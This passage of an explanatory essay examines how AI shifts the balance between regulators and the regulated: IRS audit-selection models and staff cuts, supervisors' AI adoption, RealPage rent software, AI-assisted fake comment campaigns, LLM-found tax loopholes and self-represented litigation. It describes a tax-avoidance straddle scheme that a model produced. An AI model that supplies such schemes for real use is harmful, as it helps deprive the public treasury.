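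When the IRS demands the tax and a penalty, the partners can appeal inside the agency and then go to court. One IRS project analyses past appeals so that future audits are less likely to be overturned. That may reduce the number of appeals the agency loses, but software can't shorten the 90 days the law gives taxpayers to challenge a tax demand in the Tax Court.

Agencies also have to buy AI tools, and about 80% of the IRS's AI projects involve some contracting. In 2025 the Treasury began requiring Secretary-level approval for every new contract, and the IRS procurement office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June. The IRS could renew its contract for a platform that supports several AI projects only six months at a time. Rules like these slow the switch to newer and cheaper models.

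### Fewer people and more software

The IRS shrank by a quarter between January and May 2025, from about 103,000 employees to 77,000. It lost a similar share of its revenue agents, who conduct the harder audits. It has since hired more than 4,000 people, but its headcount is mostly unchanged (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the lost staff.

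With a quarter of the staff gone, those who remain must each do a third more work to match the agency's output in January 2025. If AI works ten times as fast as a person, it would have to do about 28% of all the work to make up the difference, according to the multiplier formula. This is possible in a job with so much reading and drafting. But it would leave the agency no extra capacity to keep up with taxpayers, whose accountants have AI too.

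The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022, 126 in June 2025 and 225 in December 2025. These counts are poor evidence that the IRS got more work done. Some of the growth came from listing older projects late, 61% of the June 2025 projects were still in development, and over a quarter of the entries had no information on how the project would benefit the agency.

The staff cuts also affected the IRS's AI projects. The agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 people who worked on AI, and the chief technology officer's AI team suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. One official told GAO that the IRS might never use a model that ranks returns for audit, because the program may no longer have the staff to do the audits. Officials also expect the models to get worse in the long run, because they are trained on audit results and fewer auditors will produce fewer of them.

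The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, shrank at the same time, from about 5,000 staff to about 4,200 by May 2025. That August it set up a task force to spread AI through the agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 in late 2024 to about 1,100.

### Banks and their supervisors

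Finance is the one industry where researchers have asked companies and their regulators the same survey questions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Among firms, 40% had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 20% of regulators. Nearly half of the regulators were still exploring AI or not using it.

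Other surveys give very different figures. A December 2025 report by the Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies the technology supervisors use, found that 30% of financial institutions and 2% of supervisors had broadly deployed generative AI, according to S&P Global. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that about three-quarters of supervisors used some AI in 2026, up from a quarter a year earlier, but its survey had only 35 respondents.

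| Survey | What it counts | Firms | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026 | Advanced adoption of any AI | 40% | 20% |
| Cambridge SupTech Lab, December 2025 | Broad deployment of generative AI | 30% | 2% |
| Financial Stability Institute, early 2025 | Any use of generative AI in supervision | not asked | 29% |
| Central Banking, 2026 | Any use of AI in supervision | not asked | 74% |

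Many supervisors appear to have begun using AI, but few appear to rely on it. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a study for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed 42 authorities. Twelve were using generative AI, mostly to draft, summarise or translate documents. Staff needed the tool to complete a supervisory process at only one authority.

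Regulators use AI less in the later steps of a case. In the Cambridge survey, 31% were testing or using it to watch markets for misconduct, but only 16% to collect evidence. 9% had fully deployed it for market monitoring and 6% for collecting evidence. Many supervisors keep sensitive data off the cloud, and 46% use no cloud services at all. This rules out many commercial models, although supervisors could run open-weight models on their own hardware.

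A bank that is ahead of its supervisor in adopting AI isn't necessarily harder to supervise. Four of the five most common uses in the industry are back-office work such as process automation, and only 14% of firms call AI transformational for their strategy. A customer service chatbot, for example, doesn't help a bank launder money. Some of the banks' AI also helps supervisors, since 57% of firms are at least testing AI for fraud detection.

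The adoption gap does affect whether supervisors understand the firms they oversee. According to Global News's report on the Cambridge survey, only 24% of authorities collect data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. A supervisor that has never asked which banks let AI decide on loans can't inspect those systems, however good its own software is.

### Whom the software selects

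A better ranking of cases can point an agency toward weaker targets. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) showed this with IRS data from about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which revealed how much tax people at each income had failed to report. People with the highest incomes were the most likely to misreport, and they misreported the most on average. The study trained several models and had each one pick the 0.644% of taxpayers it ranked highest, which was the average audit rate in those years.

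| What ranks the taxpayers | Audits that found nothing | Revenue per year | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method, by chance of a misreport | 12.8% | $6.1 billion | $210 million |
| Random forest, by chance of a misreport | 3.5% | $3.1 billion | $80 million |
| Random forest, by amount misreported | 23.3% | $10.2 billion | $500 million |
| Perfect knowledge of the amounts | 0% | $29.4 billion | $330 million |

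A random forest is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. When one was used to choose tax audits by predicting only whether someone had misreported more than $200, it was right far more often than the older method but brought in half as much money. It mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes, whose misreports were easier to predict, and nobody from the top fifth. When it predicted the amount misreported instead, it selected more people with high incomes and more than tripled the revenue, though more of its audits found nothing.

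The choice of target therefore matters more than accuracy. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025), the IRS treats the no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing, as a key measure of how well it selects returns. An agency that judged models by that rate alone would choose the one that never audits the top fifth.

Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million. Auditing a taxpayer in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by mail. Except for that ratio, the figures below are invented.

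| | Worker who claims a tax credit | Business owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the return is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Tax recovered if it is wrong | $3,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected recovery | $2,700 | $24,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $100 (by mail) | $4,100 (in person) |
| Expected recovery per dollar spent | $27 | about $6 |

If the agency can do only ten audits, whatever they cost, it should audit ten owners and expect to recover $240,000, compared with $27,000 from ten workers. But if it is limited to a budget of $10,000, it can either audit two owners and expect $48,000, or send letters to 100 workers and expect $270,000. A program that maximises revenue would send the letters. A better model would change that choice only if it found owners who owed more than about $110,000 each on average.

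A bigger budget also changes the answer. Suppose there are only 100 such workers. Once the agency has written to all of them, it spends any further money on auditing owners. An extra $41,000 would pay for ten owner audits that recover $240,000, almost six times their cost, but the agency with $10,000 would do none of them. In the study, the audits fell almost entirely on people with low incomes whichever model supplied the predictions, so the budget and the cost of each audit caused this pattern.

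Some of that cost difference is a policy choice. The IRS decided to audit tax credits by mail and to treat a missing reply as an admission. An earlier study found that up to 75% of such audits ended against the taxpayer because the letter went unanswered, never arrived or got an insufficient response. Some of those people may have owed nothing. Random audits miss some of the evasion by high earners, so the later study probably understates what auditing them would recover. It also couldn't test the IRS's own models, which are secret.

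Some low-cost detection methods favor violations that are easy to see, even when they don't rank cases. In a trial in nine French departments, the tax authority used AI to search aerial photographs and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. Pools are easy to see from the air, unlike money in an offshore company.

The IRS tried to shift its audits toward richer taxpayers. In September 2023 it promised fewer audits of workers who claim the earned income tax credit and said it would use AI to choose large partnerships for audit. The next month it wrote to 483 partnerships with a discrepancy in their balance sheets, according to TIGTA (2026). Such letters cost far less than audits, and these, unusually, went to taxpayers with accountants.

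Partnerships are hard to audit. According to Tax Notes, on average more than 80% of audits of large partnerships for 2010 to 2018 led to no change in the return, twice the rate for large corporations, and when the IRS did change a return, the average adjustment was negative $264,000. The IRS had not used representative samples of returns to build its models for choosing which partnerships to audit. Among partnerships of all sizes, the share of audits that led to no change rose from 44% for tax year 2014 to 47% for 2021.

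Congress gave the IRS about $79 billion in 2022, but later laws cut what it can spend to about $26 billion. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told the Senate in April 2026 that he wanted to improve collections "beyond historical norms". In the study, a smaller enforcement budget combined with a revenue goal pushed audits toward the poor, and Sahadi reports that AI could raise the rate of audits by mail. The latest audit rates are for tax year 2021, when the IRS audited 0.3% of filers. That was before the cuts, so the prediction remains untested.

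The IRS is also weak at checking its own AI tools. In September 2026 the inspector general reviewed five AI tools that help choose cases. Two had no documented assessment of their impact, and four had no records of testing the quality of their data, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Accounting Today reported that after the inspector general's 2025 review, the IRS agreed to plan how to monitor whether its models produce the results it expects, subject to staffing constraints.

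### Companies that write for machine readers

A company that knows a machine will read its reports can change what it writes. The economists Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang found evidence of this in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*. They used the SEC's logs of report downloads and counted an IP address as a machine if it fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that could expect many machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process.

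Their best test compares words from two lists. Investors' programs often gauge a report's mood by counting negative words. The older lists came from general English, so they counted ordinary accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance. After that, companies whose reports were often read by machines used fewer of the negative words on the new list, relative to those found only on the older list. Before 2011 they showed no such pattern. This makes it unlikely that the companies were simply doing better, since better news should have reduced both kinds of word.

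Those machines mostly belonged to investors, and a report with a gentler tone may still be true. This is less of a problem for a regulator who checks facts than for a trader who measures tone. But some supervisors are now building tools that measure something close to tone. Prenio describes one that analyzes the minutes of bank board meetings and reports how far each director dominates the discussion and how diverse the opinions were. A bank that knew of such a tool could write more disagreement into its minutes.

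AI also makes this adjustment easier. Companies used to have to wait for Loughran and McDonald to publish their word list to learn which words counted. Now a supervisor may summarise documents with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and the bank can run its draft through the same product before sending it. This gives the bank the advantage, because it can revise as often as it likes and the supervisor sees only the final version.

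Tax authorities guard against returns written to avoid audits partly through secrecy. The IRS, for example, doesn't publish how it selects returns. Tax authorities also rely on reports from employers and banks, which the taxpayer can't reword. Random audits help too, because nothing in a return affects whether it is drawn. These audits also provide the unbiased data that made the study of audit selection possible, but they take up auditors' time on people who mostly owe little additional tax.

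### Rent-setting software

Sometimes AI is part of the offence itself. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large landlords. According to the US Justice Department, competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases, and the software used it to recommend prices that helped them avoid undercutting one another. Agreeing on rents directly would have been a crime. RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

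The news organisation ProPublica noticed the problem with RealPage's rent-setting software before the regulator did, and published an investigation in October 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024 and proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, just over three years after the article. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It includes a court-appointed monitor but no fine. In separate lawsuits by renters, landlords agreed to pay more than $140 million.

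Investigation, pleading and bargaining took up most of those three years. Antitrust lawyers had to explain how shared data could replace a conversation between rivals, but the case was easier than some future ones will be because nobody disputed that the software used the data. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a market with a few sellers. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price, without communicating and without any instruction to do so.

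American competition law forbids agreements between rivals but not high prices as such. If two landlords each bought a program that behaved as Calvano's did, an investigator might find no shared data and no agreement, only rents that were too high. AI could help the investigator show that the prices looked unnatural, but a court would still have no law under which to punish the landlords.

### The power to compel and to punish

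A good reply to all this is that a regulator doesn't need to match a company's spending. It can make the company hand over evidence that a private opponent would have to find, and lawmakers can raise the penalty until even a small chance of getting caught deters companies. In the invented example near the start, AI cut the agency's chance of winning from 50% to about 30%. Raising the penalty from 50 million to a little over 80 million would restore the original deterrence at no cost to the agency.

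A larger penalty, however, gives the firm more reason to defend itself. If the firm doubles its spending, the agency's chance drops to about 18%, so the penalty has to reach about 140 million. A penalty also can't usefully exceed what the firm can pay, and legislatures cap many penalties. Prosecutors often give up a fine in exchange for a quick change in conduct, as they did in the settlement with RealPage. Higher penalties are still the cheapest remedy for large firms that can pay them, but they work only if prosecutors seek them.

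The power to compel data is worth more than a better model, and its value depends on who produces the data. Black and colleagues argue that reports from third parties, such as foreign banks, would reduce the uncertainty that makes high earners' misreports hard to predict. A better model would not do that if the income is missing from its data.

Orders aimed at particular companies depend on who leads the agency. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and the consulting firm McKinsey, to explain their role in software that uses personal data to set individual prices. FTC staff published initial findings in January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman that week, had voted against publishing them.

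## Lobbying and public comments on rules

A company can try to change a rule while an agency is still writing it, rather than waiting to fight its enforcement. American agencies write most of the detailed rules on subjects such as air pollution and telecoms. Staff publish a draft, which anyone can comment on, and then revise it. A board or commission votes on the revised version, and opponents can still challenge the final rule in court.

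Lobbying and public comments can influence a rule at every stage. Company lawyers and engineers talk to the staff who write the draft and send them signed technical letters. The board learns from public comments how many people object, which matters most to members who face election. Federal agencies must consider comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). They don't have to count them like votes, but a huge number of objections can frighten some politicians and give others an excuse to oppose the rule.

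### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of them were fake.

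An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The group's lobbying firm hired three companies that normally collect the contact details of potential customers. On the other side, a 19-year-old student submitted millions of comments in favour of the rules.

The commission repealed the rules, but the comments may not have changed its mind. According to Fierce Network, the industry group said it hoped to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover", which suggests he had probably already decided. The roughly four million people who wrote under their own names were most clearly harmed, since their comments made up less than a fifth of the total.

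### Letters to legislators

When a mass campaign sent an agency the same letter 10,000 times, the agency could treat it as one argument, and few citizens had time to write something more specific. A language model can now write 10,000 different letters, each with its own details.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether such letters would fool legislators. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, to write more. They sent about 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to over 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

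Kreps and Kriner then compared how often legislators replied to each kind of letter. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they report an overall gap of 2%, and no gap on three of the six issues. A reply is a weak sign of influence, because a staff member can send one without telling the legislator, and the experiment didn't measure votes. But GPT-3 was far weaker than the models on sale in 2026, so legislators today would probably find it even harder to tell the letters apart.

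Legislators can also use AI to answer constituents. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared how much constituents trusted boilerplate replies, replies written by a person, and replies written wholly or partly by AI. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* concludes from their work that AI can increase trust by making replies more personal. Greater trust helps the legislator, but a constituent can't tell from a more personal reply whether anyone considered her argument.

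### Gas heaters in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to shift households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set targets for heat pumps of 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and put a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item. It got more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

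Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper after publication that AI had not written these letters. He wouldn't say how the company produced them, but he had earlier said it contacted over half a million people.

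Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the district's staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had really written. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the letters. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) relies on those three replies when it calls the comments fake. But even if the five were a random sample, the share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also found one email that thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted, which suggests that somebody was careless but doesn't show how often this happened.

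It is also hard to say how much the emails mattered. Many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes, according to *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) on the blog Legal Planet. But a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban in 2023, and a US attorney had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. At least two members would have had to change their votes for the rules to pass.

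Opponents seem to have won substantial concessions before the emails arrived. In October 2024 the local gas utility sent a signed letter, SoCalGas' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), opposing a draft that it said would have required all new buildings to have electric heating. The version that reached the board let people keep buying gas appliances and pay a fee. Earthjustice, which supported the rules, also ran a letter-writing campaign, *Tell SoCal regulators*, in which it accused the gas industry of flooding the agency with comments.

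A much smaller number of letters may have been enough to sway regulators near San Francisco. A software company that advertises AI-written letters sent the air district at least 85 emails against a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the emails and denied that AI was involved. Ten of the supposed senders said they had written nothing. The district's staff have since recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). At least some of the letters date from 2025, so the payment doesn't prove that Chevron funded them.

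| Campaign | Messages | Did AI write them? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | 8.5 million from the industry group, millions from one student | No, simpler software | The FCC repealed the rules |
| Southern California, 2025 | Over 20,000 | The company says no | The board rejected the rules, 7–5 |
| Bay Area, 2025–26 | At least 85 | The business group says no | Staff proposed a one-year delay |

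In both California cases, people complained that someone had used their names without permission. This kind of fraud doesn't require AI, but AI makes it harder to spot because the letters no longer look alike.

### Is it an arms race?

Schneier and Sanders describe contests like these as arms races in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on Schneier's website. They argue that when people use AI to send more and longer comments, officials have to use AI to read them. Either side will probably lose any lead soon because the other can adopt the same technology, while the companies that sell the AI earn money from both sides.

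The claim that each side must adopt AI makes sense for reading comments. A person spending one minute on each of the 22 million comments of 2017 would have needed about 200 working years. If the comments averaged 300 words, a model as cheap as Phi 4 could read them all for about $1,000. But American agencies that use AI to make rules take a legal risk that lobbyists who use it to write comments do not. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

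In Los Angeles, though, the staff needed to know who had written the comments, and a model can't tell that from the text. Some agencies are considering systems that screen out AI-generated comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a system would reject a letter that a resident had tidied up with ChatGPT and accept one that a lobbyist had typed by hand and signed with the resident's name. Both Californian air districts have instead looked at replacing email with a website for comments, which would deal with the false names without AI if it verified identities.

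California's governor signed Senate Bill 1159 on September 30, 2026, after both houses passed it without a vote against. The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, and it frees agencies from having to treat messages from bots as if humans had sent them. People may still use AI to help with their own letters, as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

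CiviClick supports the law and says that it already complies. If Clevinger is right that AI didn't write the letters, the new ban might not have covered the campaign that prompted it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 elected officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate the two campaigns.

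Even if any lead in the technology is temporary, a side that leads for one month can win a vote that affects, for decades, the people a rule would protect. New York's attorney general published her findings four years after the fake comments of 2017. The public learned about CiviClick's role in Los Angeles eight months after the vote, and California's law came fifteen months after it. Meanwhile the board had sent the rules back to a committee without a timetable. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives between 2027 and 2053, an average of more than 90 a year, though fewer in the early years while households still had their old heaters.

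AI can sometimes give ordinary people the advantage. In Britain, a service called Objector.ai finds grounds for objecting to a planning application and writes the formal objection, which a resident might otherwise have needed a consultant to do. But the vice mayor of Vacaville, California, says AI-generated requests for public records are slowing the city's answers to everyone else.

The claim about suppliers is the weakest of the three when applied to lobbying. If CiviClick had used a language model to write its 20,000 letters at 300 words each, the 8 million or so tokens would have cost $300 at GPT-4's 2023 price and about $1 at Phi 4's. Someone who ran an open-weight model would have paid its developer nothing. Reaching half a million people was the expensive part of the campaign, so the money probably went to consultants, advertisers and owners of contact lists. AI companies profit from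 the rise in total use, as Schneier and Sanders say, but comment campaigns add very little to it.

### Looking for loopholes first

Agencies and companies can also use AI to examine the text of a rule. In *Shelter Check*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) proposed a system that would search tax law for unintended loopholes, which Congress or the Treasury could then close. They warned that if large accounting or law firms built the system first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury".

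Three years later, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested how close models were to doing this. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, they collected 36 known strategies, most from a public list of schemes that the IRS considers abusive. For each one, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 18 of the 72 answers would work, 11 from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

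One of o1-preview's answers seemed to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund whose straddle has lost $100 on one bet and gained $100 on the other. The fund closes the losing bet first, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same year, only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer can report an $80 loss.

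The expert gave this strategy the top mark, but the three researchers later wrote that it would probably lose in court, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). It could still be useful to a tax adviser, because a taxpayer who discloses a strategy can often avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in law, and many taxpayers hope that nobody will audit them.

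Models also often failed to recognise strategies that don't work. The researchers made each of the 36 strategies unworkable by changing one step. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of them viable, meaning at least arguable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. An expert therefore has to check each strategy the models produce. If each check took nine hours at $1,000 an hour, and a quarter of the strategies worked, each working strategy would cost $36,000 to find. A firm whose client would save millions would pay that. A tax authority that is losing staff might not, even though closing a loophole would close it to everyone.

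The search is most useful while a bill is still before Congress, when a drafter can remove a loophole by changing a sentence and nobody has used it yet. Advisers can search the published bill on the same day, but their clients can't use the results until it becomes law. Two of the 36 strategies exploit flaws in the 2017 tax law that a search before the vote might have caught.

Suppose a bill contains 100 loopholes, and the legislature and the advisers each independently find half of them. The legislature closes 50, and the advisers find 25 of the 50 that remain. If better AI lets each side find 90, the legislature leaves only 10 open and the advisers find 9 of those. If the legislature doesn't search, the advisers find 90. Equal tools therefore favour the legislature, and more so as the tools improve, but only if it searches first and acts on what it finds. It has no head start on laws already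 in force.

Some loopholes exist because a lobbyist asked for them, so legislators may not want to close them. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, suggest that bodies outside government could also test every new law and put the results in a public database. If a charity published a loophole before the vote, leaving it in would be more embarrassing, but if Congress left it in anyway, the charity would have advertised it to people who could use it. Their prototype translates the law into computer code and simulates what taxpayers could do, but they found that language models were not yet good enough at the translation.

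It isn't publicly known whether accounting firms already run such searches, and they would have good reason to keep quiet. Van Durme said during earlier tests with GPT-4 that a better-funded company could be making faster progress than his team, according to Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*. The researchers gave all 36 strategies to the IRS but published only five, so as not to help people avoid tax.

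### AI companies as lobbyists

AI companies lobby on the rules that govern AI. The number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while lobbying on immigration stayed about level. Journalists led by the Centro Latinoamericano de Investigación Periodística, a Latin American centre for investigative reporting, documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions by technology companies in several countries between 2012 and 2025. These figures don't measure how often the lobbying succeeded.

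AI companies also have influence that such counts don't include. Officials often depend on the companies to explain what their systems can do, and a company that many businesses rely on can threaten to leave a country whose rules it dislikes.

Companies don't always get their way when they lobby. In late September 2026, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a policy that favours self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding on dozens of bills about AI and privacy, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The governor signed one that bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers, despite opposition led by the state's chamber of commerce.

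An agency writing rules on AI also has a reason to sort public comments with an open-weight model, because renting a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would make it depend on a company the rule would restrain.

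## Courts and people without lawyers

Companies that lose a fight over a rule often challenge it in court, with lawyers who have done so many times. A tenant or a dismissed worker may go to court once in her life. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players" who litigate often, such as insurers and prosecutors, from "one-shotters" who rarely do, such as a divorcing spouse or the victim of a car crash. He argued that litigating often gives repeat players advantages even if courts apply the law impartially.

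Litigants who are often in court know the procedure, have specialists on hand and spread the work of learning over many cases. This is the disadvantage that AI does most to reduce for people who rarely go to court, because a chatbot can explain which court hears a dispute, find the relevant statute and draft a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and couldn't find one to take the cases, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and in one case they have partly defeated the university's attempt to have it thrown out.

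Other advantages date from before the dispute. Repeat players write the contract and build up a record. A landlord with a thousand flats can photograph each one when a tenant moves in, and a chatbot can't supply that evidence two years later to a tenant who took no photographs. Repeat players also get to know court staff. Galanter cites an observer of small-claims courts who thought the clerk was more receptive to creditors he saw regularly than to debtors he had never met.

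Litigants who are often in court can also take more risk on each case. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $40,000 at trial. Her claim is worth $20,000 on average, but she may accept $12,000 because she can't afford to end up with nothing. An insurer with 1,000 such claims saves $8 million on average, compared with going to trial, if everyone accepts that offer. A chatbot can tell the driver that $12,000 is low, which helps if she didn't know, but she would still get nothing if she refused the offer and lost.

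Repeat players' longest-lasting advantage is their influence on the law itself. American courts follow earlier rulings, and settlements usually don't create precedents. An insurer can therefore settle the cases where it expects an unfavourable ruling and take to trial the ones it expects to win. Claimants have little reason to refuse a settlement, since they don't expect to be in court again. Galanter expected precedents to favour repeat players as a result. AI makes precedents easier to find, but if he was right, more of them will help repeat players than one-shotters.

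Galanter called his essay speculative. According to *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on the research the essay inspired, nobody had yet shown that repeat play matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead. The disadvantage of having no lawyer is better documented, and is the one chatbots might reduce.

### More people in court

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts since 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

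| Self-represented cases in US federal courts | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Outcome: a judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Outcome: the parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Outcome: the self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Outcome: the self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

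The outcomes in the table cover cases that ended within 180 days, and their "after" figures cover the whole period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The other "after" figures are from 2025.

Almost all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number nearly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent and securities cases barely changed. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI, so no single court's policy can explain the rise.

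Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so this figure isn't the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. The sample also came from a public archive that relies on uploads, mainly by lawyers, journalists and researchers, and underrepresents self-represented cases.

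Because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, Shah and Levy had no comparison group, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used prisoners as a comparison group in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. All three work for a company that makes legal AI tests, but their court results don't depend on those tests. Across 89 federal districts, the self-represented share rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners between 2022 and 2025, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison accounts for anything that affected both groups in a district, such as a change in how clerks record cases. But it can't account for anything that affected only people outside prison, and about nine in ten prisoners' cases were already self-represented, which left little room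 for a rise.

Economic strain may also help explain the rise in lawsuits filed by people without lawyers. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that consumer debt and defaults have risen along with AI, and that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. He added that people now use AI to write everything, so finding it in complaints doesn't show that they wouldn't have sued without it.

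The recession comparison suggests that debt explains only a small part of the surge. Zhang and colleagues count 86% more self-represented cases in 2025 than in 2022, a far larger rise than during the recession, in half the time. People short of money also use California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear, but lawsuits there didn't increase.

Fee waivers also give some evidence. Federal courts charge $405 to file a case but waive the fee for people who can't afford it. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Given its counts of filings, the number of plaintiffs with a waiver rose by about 30%, while the number without one rose by about 70%. Most of the new plaintiffs could therefore pay. AI probably accounts for much of the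 surge, but Tashea is right that nobody has measured how much.

These figures cover a small part of the legal system. State and local courts hear over 90% of American civil cases, and many of the people without lawyers there didn't choose to be in court. In New York, 98% of tenants facing eviction had no lawyer in 2013. The federal surge came from plaintiffs, so it is weak evidence about whether AI helps tenants defend themselves.

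### Getting into court and winning

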